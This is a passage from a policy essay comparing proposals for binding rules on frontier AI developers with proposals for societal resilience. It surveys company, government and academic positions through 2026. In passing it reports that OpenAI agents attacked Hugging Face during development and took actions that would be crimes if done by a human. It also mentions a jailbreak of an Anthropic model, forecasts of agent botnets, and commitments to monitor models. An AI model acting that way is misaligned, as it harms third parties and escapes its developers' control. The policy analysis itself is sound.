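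OpenAI became much more specific on 2 June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked Congress to require frontier developers to assess severe risks, protect unreleased models against theft, hire outside auditors every year and report serious incidents. Before release, the most capable models would also have to undergo tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. President Trump had just set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating such models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, so OpenAI was asking for more than the White House required.

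Resilience is the third part of that blueprint, after the duties on developers and the plans for CAISI. OpenAI argues that strong institutions are necessary but not sufficient, because no test can eliminate every risk. It therefore argues that the government should also invest in defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Resilience in this plan complements regulation by addressing the risk that remains after it.

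The blueprint is still weaker than Altman's 2023 proposal. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not want the process to discourage iterative deployment, and it wanted the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks.

Zvi welcomed the document but asked what should happen if a test revealed a grave danger. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he guessed that the security agencies would step in, even without specific authority, and that the labs would cooperate. He may be right, but the outcome would then depend on who was in office. Zvi also doubted that fines of a few million dollars would compel a large developer to do anything, and feared that Congress might displace the state laws and then never act again. Dean W. Ball, whom Zvi quotes, liked the plan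 because he thought tests run by a civilian office, mostly in the open, were less likely to turn into a licensing system.

Later that summer, OpenAI broadened the word "resilience" to include regulation. Its *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes democratic decisions about how to review and deploy models as central to resilience, and applies the term to a national system that allows both safety and innovation. If resilience already includes testing before release, it hardly makes sense to ask whether resilience replaces that testing. Legislators would benefit from asking companies that praise resilience which duties it includes.

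On 9 September, a few weeks after the news about Hugging Face, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules under which a developer's duties would depend on what its models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, he wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Laboratories could agree on standards among themselves, but these would "complement—not replace" federal law. He also treated resilience as a complement, listing better national preparedness among his federal measures, beside testing and incident reports.

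NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal. It was one compared with 2025, but OpenAI had already asked for mandatory tests in June. The September proposals differed mostly in scope. The June blueprint concerned incidents with deployed models, while Lehane also wanted companies to notify the victims when a model breaks into someone else's systems during development. He asked governments to decide when developers should slow down or stop. OpenAI had warned during the summer that a patchwork of state requirements would hold innovators back, but Lehane now endorsed four Californian bills and encouraged the states to keep legislating until Congress acted.

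Lehane attributed the change on the state bills to a recent jump in capabilities. He also argued that people will not adopt a technology they don't trust, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want rules. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House suspect that OpenAI instead wants rules to protect the leading companies and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane responds that the duties should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. That would spare the startups a16z worries about, but it fits poorly with a rule based on capability, because a small firm could one day build a dangerous model too.

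OpenAI kept to this position in the following days. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that on 14 September OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive also endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews of AI companies' technology.

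### How the other large developers compare

Other developers share parts of OpenAI's view of resilience but disagree about the law. The table gives the date of each position. The entries for Meta, Google and Microsoft are from 2023 to 2025, so they do not show how those companies reacted to the incidents of summer 2026.

| Developer | Upstream rules | Downstream enforcement | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
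| OpenAI | For licences (May 2023); for voluntary testing (March 2025); for mandatory national rules (September 2026) | For criminal penalties for spreading AI-generated intimate images without consent (June 2026) | Complement to binding rules (June and September 2026) |
| Meta | Own policy against releasing high-risk models (February 2025); refused to sign the EU code (July 2025) | Sued the maker of an app that creates fake nude images (June 2025) | Open models let large institutions check bad actors (July 2024) |
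| Google | For federal preemption of state laws on frontier models (March 2025); agreed to sign the EU code (July 2025) | For relying on existing law and on those who deploy a model (March 2025) | Uses an AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws in software (since 2024) |
| Microsoft | For licences for the most capable models (May 2023); signed the EU code (2025) | For a federal law against deepfake fraud (July 2024) | For "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure (May 2023) |
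| Anthropic | Agreed to sign the EU code (July 2025); for an option to slow or pause frontier development (June 2026) | Bans abusers and publishes reports on them (2025) | Trains its models to help cyber defenders (2025) |

All five companies support enforcement and resilience in some form, so a company's enthusiasm for them is a poor predictor of whether it will accept binding rules. The companies differ mainly in the column on upstream rules.

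Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that giving many people access to AI models through open weights is safer than concentrating the models in a few hands. He reasoned that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large companies can keep criminal gangs in check because they have far more computing power to run them. He also wanted open models to be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology.

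This argument relies entirely on resilience, because nobody can withdraw the model if the argument turns out to be wrong. It works if the institutions with the most computing power use that power to protect everyone else, including the rural clinics that cannot keep up by themselves. Zuckerberg has since qualified his position, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish as open source.

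That same month Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt the European companies that build on them.

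Kaplan had a point about the scope, since the safety chapter asks for independent outside evaluations in some cases, which the Act does not spell out. But if Meta had objected only to the rules on copyright or transparency, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as Elon Musk's company xAI did. Even without signing, Meta still has to comply with the AI Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

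Google had similar complaints but agreed to sign the code. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, feared the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe and might expose trade secrets, but he hoped they would give Europeans access to good tools. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Google argued that a developer often cannot see or control what its customers do with a model, so responsibility should usually lie with whoever deploys it. Like a16z's similar view, this argument is weak when the developer could have discovered a model's dangerous abilities in its own tests.

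Microsoft went furthest in 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, proposed licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them. He also wanted the government to require safety brakes, like those built into lifts and trains, in AI systems that control power grids or water supplies. This would make resilience partly a legal duty. Microsoft owns many such data centres and could afford the licences more easily than a newcomer.

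Anthropic is the furthest from treating resilience as a substitute for regulation. According to Transformer, it called in June 2026 for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, because it thought AI might begin to improve itself sooner than many people expect. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that commercial competition can make the risks worse and that the industry should slow down, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI's original argument assumed that society would have time to adapt between models. Anthropic wants governments and developers to be able to provide that time if models arrive too quickly.

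## Governments that preferred to regulate uses

Some governments have also wanted the law to regulate how people use AI and leave the models mostly alone. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to write that preference into the EU's AI Act during its final negotiations. The negotiators had already agreed on tiers, with stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

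In a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments accepted that AI systems need comprehensive regulation but argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They therefore supported binding rules for applications but proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications. For example, a hospital's diagnostic software would have to meet legal requirements, while the developer of the model inside it would follow a code of conduct.

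It was unclear how mandatory this self-regulation would be. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes a code that would bind only the companies that signed it, but Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that the governments wanted its rules on conduct and transparency to bind everyone. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that companies could face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

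The governments' main reason was economic. They wanted European companies to compete at the frontier and feared that "un-tested norms" would hold them back. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications instead of technology if it wanted to play in the "top AI league", as DailyAI reported.

Critics attributed the proposal to pressure from two foundation model developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both stood to gain from a code without penalties. But the governments openly wanted to help companies like these, so they might have written the same paper without lobbying. Italy also signed, though neither company is Italian. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November, and European Parliament officials walked out of the talks over the change.

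### What the EU required in the end

The three governments lost on the main point. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

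These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. They bind even companies that did not sign the code of practice, such as Meta.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Conservative government also chose to regulate uses rather than models in a March 2023 white paper. The paper set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. A medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks, but no regulator would be responsible for the models. In July 2024, the Labour government that followed promised legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

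Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but no law forbids the training itself. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not cover models that foreign companies train abroad and sell to British customers.

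The government has meanwhile invested in resilience. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilot schemes used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The October budget included £120 million more for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

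The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs, concluded in November that this was not enough. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised AISI's work but pointed out that it depends on the companies' cooperation. Nothing guarantees that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an accident, and it can't make a company act if they disagree about a danger. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause risky training or prohibit a release, as the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. The committee also wants to criminalise the misuse of models, but it sees this as one of five approaches that would each be too limited alone.

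Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough and called for human control of AI, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports. But he presented these as principles for an international agreement under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

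The law he promised to pass at home is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it toughens security rules for essential services such as health and energy, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would put most of the legal burden of resilience on potential victims. A British hospital could soon have a legal deadline for reporting an AI-assisted break-in, while the company whose model carried it out would have no equivalent duty.

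### Japan's voluntary law

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that mainly promotes the use of AI. The government may investigate providers and give them guidance, but providers can decide whether to respond. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the government admitted in its draft reform that some did not cooperate.

A government panel presented that draft on 27 November 2026. Voluntary cooperation would remain the general rule, but providers of highly capable services with enough users in Japan would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They would also have to alert the state to serious harm. The government would recommend a correction, and would issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation without good reason. Companies would face a penalty only for disobeying an order or a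 demand for information.

The newspaper Nikkei reported that fines could reach 100 million yen, about $627,000, though the draft gives no figure. A large developer could easily afford that. The power to demand information may matter more, since Japan's experience suggests that the companies a government most needs to question are the least likely to cooperate voluntarily. The bill is due to reach parliament in 2027.

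### Washington's voluntary arrangements

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended those requirements because Congress had never put them into a statute.

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan combined deregulation with resilience. Agencies were to look for federal rules that hindered AI, consider a state's AI laws when awarding grants, and review Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations begun under Biden. For resilience, the Department of Homeland Security was to set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. Institutions with federal research funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, which makes it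 harder to obtain the ingredients of a pathogen. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, was to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks.

None of these defences depended on the deregulation. The review of FTC cases fits poorly with the idea that the law should focus on misuse, because the FTC pursues companies that deceive consumers.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 came closer to the programme a16z had proposed. Agencies must strengthen their own systems, set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and give state and local authorities better access to defensive AI tools, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order names the federal statutes on identity fraud,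 computer crime and wire fraud, according to *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

Developers may also voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still called it a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. Trump had postponed a broader version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

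After the summer's incidents, the White House asked AI companies for more controls, again without a law. At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. These are upstream measures, but they are not legally binding. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" them later, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

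CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" meet by the January date. It is therefore too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises.

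In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the FTC could punish a company that breaks a public commitment. But the accord does not define what counts as failure, so somebody would have to decide.

### Restriction without a statute

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out preclearance, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the instruction covered every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut the models off for all customers.

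The department reportedly acted after Amazon told the administration about a dangerous jailbreak of Mythos 5, a way around the model's safeguards. The White House feared that China might gain access, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model that summer, but later relented.

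So a government that had just promised not to license models kept two of them off the market for 18 days. The danger may have been real, and a quick halt may have been the right response, but export-control law suited the problem poorly. Congress wrote it to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, so the department sorted customers by nationality, even though an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. A law on model safety could have let officials order Anthropic to fix the flaw, or keep the models available to vetted defenders in the meantime.

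The Cato Institute objects that the executive can declare a model unfit for release without a specific statute, fixed criteria, published reasons or a way to appeal. Cato regards this as a threat to free speech, because a president could use the power against a company whose chatbot he finds "too woke". The threat of government action also makes companies less free to refuse agreements that are officially voluntary. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

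Cato's remedy is to define and limit the government's role, but that is hard to do without some upstream law. If officials may stop a release only when a model crosses a stated threshold, someone must first test the model against it. Anthropic drew this conclusion in June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair "statutory process", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking.

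A government without a frontier AI statute does not always restrict models at its own discretion. Britain has no such law either, and the MPs there complain that nobody has the power to halt a dangerous release. The American government could improvise because the leading developers are on its territory and its export controls are broad. A statute would not necessarily stop it from improvising unless Congress also narrowed those controls, but it would give companies rules to comply with and grounds to challenge an order that departed from them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing, and the provider can contest the decision in court.

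## The researchers' case for resilience

Researchers at universities and think tanks have also argued for resilience. Most of them work for neither an AI developer nor an investor, so the view evidently doesn't require a commercial motive. a16z and OpenAI may still hold it for different reasons.

### When a dangerous capability becomes cheap

Bernardi and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper at Stanford, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and name no funder. Their main argument is about diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to everyone else. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given standard. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

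Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies that training costs fell tenfold in two years. If costs always fell at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. A government can supervise the few companies able to spend $100 million, but it could hardly supervise everyone able to spend $1 million, and some countries will not try. Limits on access to a given capability therefore work only for a while.

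After that, society has to reduce the harm by other means, which Bernardi and colleagues divide into avoiding harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. One of their examples is an election in which someone uses AI to impersonate a candidate.

- **Avoid:** The state makes election interference a crime, and social media platforms require new users to prove that they are human.
- **Defend:** Public campaigns teach voters to be sceptical, platforms label fakes, and cameras attach a record of origin to genuine footage.
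- **Remedy:** Officials investigate openly and, in an extreme case, hold the election again. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes, though not because of AI.

Adaptation depends heavily on the kind of harm, because a government can repeat an election but has no comparable remedy for a pandemic.

Adaptation is also hard to organise, because it requires thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to act. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that this can take too long. Society took decades to act against smoking after the danger became widely understood.

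The researchers present limits on models and adaptation as complementary. They compare the limits to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation to measures that protect people from the warming that happens anyway. In an appendix, they say their main worry is that readers will take the paper as a reason to neglect limits on models. Adaptation also depends on some rules for developers, because defenders need to know what is coming. The researchers suggest that developers could register large training runs, share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and report how customers use their models.

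### The case against nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, make the stronger claim that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in 2025. Kapoor is also a senior fellow at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long supported open-source software. That may incline him towards open models, but it is a different kind of interest from a16z's investments.

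Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their argument about misuse doesn't depend on this forecast, since a criminal can use a new model without waiting for a company to reorganise around it. They argue that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords, so a model can't refuse the criminals without also refusing honest customers. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email.

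This is convincing for a single email. But a developer that hosts the model can see thousands of requests from one account, which may reveal a pattern that no single request does. Some requests are also more revealing than others, since few people need step-by-step help with a dangerous pathogen, and a developer can check who they are.

By nonproliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor mean policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They give three main reasons to reject it:

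- **It is hard to enforce.** The necessary knowledge is already widespread, training costs are falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. To keep working, the restrictions would have to become more and more intrusive.
- **It concentrates power.** Fewer companies would control the models, and only their own researchers would have the deep access that safety research requires.
- **It creates single points of failure.** If thousands of applications rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, as happened with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights of a closely guarded model leak, a society that has relied on guarding it has few other defences.

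Their 2026 Knight Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 came close to having all three. A law like SB 53 also acts in advance and burdens developers, but it is less extraordinary by this definition because a legislature debated and passed it.

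The researchers cite precedents for regulatory restraint. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Security researchers have also had "superhuman" tools for years, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until it fails. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders.

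The comparison with fuzzers is useful but incomplete. A fuzzer only finds flaws, and a person must carry out the rest of the attack, while the agents that ARTEX directs can do much of a break-in themselves. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders. A year later they were more cautious, allowing that AI might upset the balance again and that hospitals, schools and power grids would be at real risk.

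Their essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their economic argument but thinks AI's risks are abnormal. They report him as arguing that even developers do not know in advance which dangerous abilities a new model will have, so the government may have to keep some products off the market. This is a serious objection to any defence designed for a particular threat, but a weaker one to general measures such as backups and disease monitoring, which help whatever the cause. Those measures may still not be enough against a danger nobody foresaw, and delaying a model's release would give people time to find out whether they are.

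Narayanan and Kapoor also weaken their own case by admitting that the American government is bad at the work resilience requires and has done little of it so far. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to bring the results to small hospitals and towns. If they are right about the government, a legislator is comparing a restriction that officials can impose next month with defences that may never be built. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the government should learn to make policy properly, because restrictions will fail sooner or later, and the failure will do more damage if society is unprepared. That is a good reason to start on the defences now, but it doesn't justify dropping the restriction before they exist.

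Their argument is weakest on AI that acts against its developer's wishes. In 2025 they called the risk of such AI causing a catastrophe speculative and expected companies to notice bad behaviour early. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". But OpenAI failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face for days. This casts doubt on the assumption that developers will catch such behaviour quickly, though the attack was not a catastrophe.

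*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that society should at least build "the brakes", the ability to hold back AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they want policymakers to be ready to change course. But a government can't suddenly start supervising developers if it has no information about them or legal power over them.

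But the argument for resilience doesn't require AI to be a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it. It still concludes that the researchers' policy recommendations may be right, because strong defences are even more urgent if the technology is abnormal.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

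Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023 and takes a position between permanent restriction and none. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she separates two aims that are easy to confuse. A government may want to monitor the frontier, meaning the few developers with the largest computing clusters, or to keep one fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from terrorists. The first aim stays practical because the best models remain expensive. The second gets harder every year because a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

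She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore proposes using what she calls the **adaptation buffer**, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. During that time, a government could help infrastructure companies rebuild their security, get the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. The government could also lengthen the buffer by forecasting the capability earlier or delaying its spread.

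A hypothetical example shows why a short delay can matter. Suppose tests reveal a new hacking ability four months before a frontier model fully has it, and an open-weight model catches up eight months after that. A hospital group that needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable equipment has only 12 months' warning, so it will be exposed for six. If developers hold back the open model for six more months, the group can finish in time, but the delay won't help if it hasn't started replacing the equipment.

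Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions can gain a few months at most, and conclude that resilience should come first. But a few months may be exactly what defenders need. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, and place voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures because it could give defenders more time.

Toner herself doubts that the buffer will always be long enough, because several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. In 2025 she approved of the usual practice, in which the most advanced models stayed private and open equivalents followed months or years later. But that practice depends largely on developers' choices, and one company that publishes its best model can end the buffer for everybody. A reliable delay would probably need a rule binding developers,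 at least for the few models that reach a dangerous capability first.

Some harm may also occur before the buffer can help. According to an article in Lawfare, some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally. The article raises this as an objection to government review of releases, but the objection applies equally to preparing society for a capability's spread. Hugging Face, for example, had no warning. Toner does not claim to cover such cases. She is much less confident that society can adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because it has no experience with them.

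### Measuring resilience

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, gives a reason to invest in resilience that is unrelated to limits on models. He expects frequent AI accidents and argues that countries should compete on the benefits they keep from AI after subtracting the damage. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents and attacks, while another starts two years later, gains 90 and loses 10. The second country catches up six years after it starts. Jackson's argument is about losses that a country can survive, so it has little bearing on the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

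A government has to know how resilient its country is to act on any of these arguments. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes a way to find out. One of its four authors works at Oxford and another at Britain's AI Security Institute. The other two contributed while working at Microsoft and at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so this proposal is less independent of the industry than the others.

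It sorts the evidence into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose a country to harm, such as its reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources for an emergency, such as medical stockpiles and teams that respond to cyberattacks. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff or screening DNA orders. For each group, assessors choose things they can measure, then measure them using statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement.

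The researchers applied the framework to Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They found several weaknesses, including gaps in the cyber workforce and in preparations for health emergencies, but they did not give the country a score. Without an agreed standard or comparable results from other countries, they could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough. They also found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. No one else appears to have published an assessment using the framework.

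Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre tried out a similar tool of its own, which measures readiness for AI-related cyber risks, in Mongolia in February 2025 and discussed the questions with local experts and government officials, according to the centre's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments*.

A health minister can use such assessments to decide where to spend money, but they cannot yet show that a country is safe enough to do without limits on models. Many of the indicators measure preparations instead of results, and some are rough. For instance, the framework lists the number of GitHub users as a possible proxy for the supply of cybersecurity professionals, but that number is a poor guide to whether a rural hospital can hire one.

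The researchers also suggest that developers could adjust a model's safeguards to the resilience of the country where they offer it. This makes sense for harms that stay within a country, but a gang can use a model in a well-defended country to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one. Developers would therefore have to consider the least well-defended places an attacker could reach.

### Where the researchers part from a16z and OpenAI

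Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closest to a16z's. They too favour open models and competition, and oppose making developers responsible for every use of a general-purpose model. But a16z would require base-model developers to publish little more than basic facts, while Narayanan and Kapoor include transparency requirements, reports of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection among the policies that help however AI turns out. In a 2026 essay they added audits to the measures that both sides of the debate could support. They also wrote in that essay that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with these measures because the companies' staff would have to write the reports and give auditors access.

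The researchers also rely much less on the courts than a16z does. They think liability should play some role, but warn that the cause of a harm can be hard to establish and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful technology. They would consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, which a16z's roadmap does not propose. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell observes that the researchers' case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes.

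Since June 2026, OpenAI's position has been closer to that of Bernardi and colleagues, who want outside scrutiny of developers as well as adaptation. Toner's buffer resembles the "defenders window" that Greg Brockman describes. But OpenAI expects society to learn from early releases, whereas Toner wants to know first whether defenders are ready and is willing to delay a capability's spread to give them time.

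Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have several regulators than put one in charge of everything, so that a mistake by one does less damage. By contrast, a16z and OpenAI both ultimately want national rules for model development.

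## The case that rules on developers are still needed

Supporters of rules on developers seldom object to resilience. Anthropic (2026), for example, published a framework in June that pairs duties on developers with public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. But these supporters think society still needs the duties, because some dangers are easiest to stop at the developer and a few are almost impossible to stop anywhere else.

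### Why start with the developer

A regulator can monitor a few companies much more easily than millions of users. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counted roughly five frontier laboratories in its comments on OpenAI's June blueprint. Inspectors could visit all five, whereas criminals hide how they use a model and often live abroad. This advantage fades as falling costs let more firms build the same capability, so it supports supervising the newest models but is a weak argument for supervising everyone who trains a model.

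Developers also make the decisions that determine how dangerous a model is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that how useful a model is to a hacker or bioterrorist depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. A hospital can repair its own firewall but can't retrain a model used to attack it. Outsiders can't test a model before release unless the developer gives them access.

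Some harm happens before a model is released and involves no criminal user. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described AI agents that took actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". Prosecutors may have no one to charge in such a case. Better defences at Hugging Face might have limited the damage there, but only OpenAI could have contained its agents.

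Other mistakes are impossible to undo, such as publishing the weights of a model that turns out to be dangerous. The harm may also be too large to repair. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and he acknowledges that the real attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. A pandemic is a clearer example, because neither a trial nor a recovery fund can bring back the people it kills.

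The last argument is that a developer has too little incentive to prevent an accident if it expects to pay for only part of the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-week delay costs a developer $1 billion and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $300 billion of damage. The delay prevents $3 billion of expected damage to society. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, waiting saves it $300 million, so it has a financial reason to go ahead. Lawsuits can narrow this gap. Amodei wants to keep them, but he rejects the view that liability alone is enough, in a passage that Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

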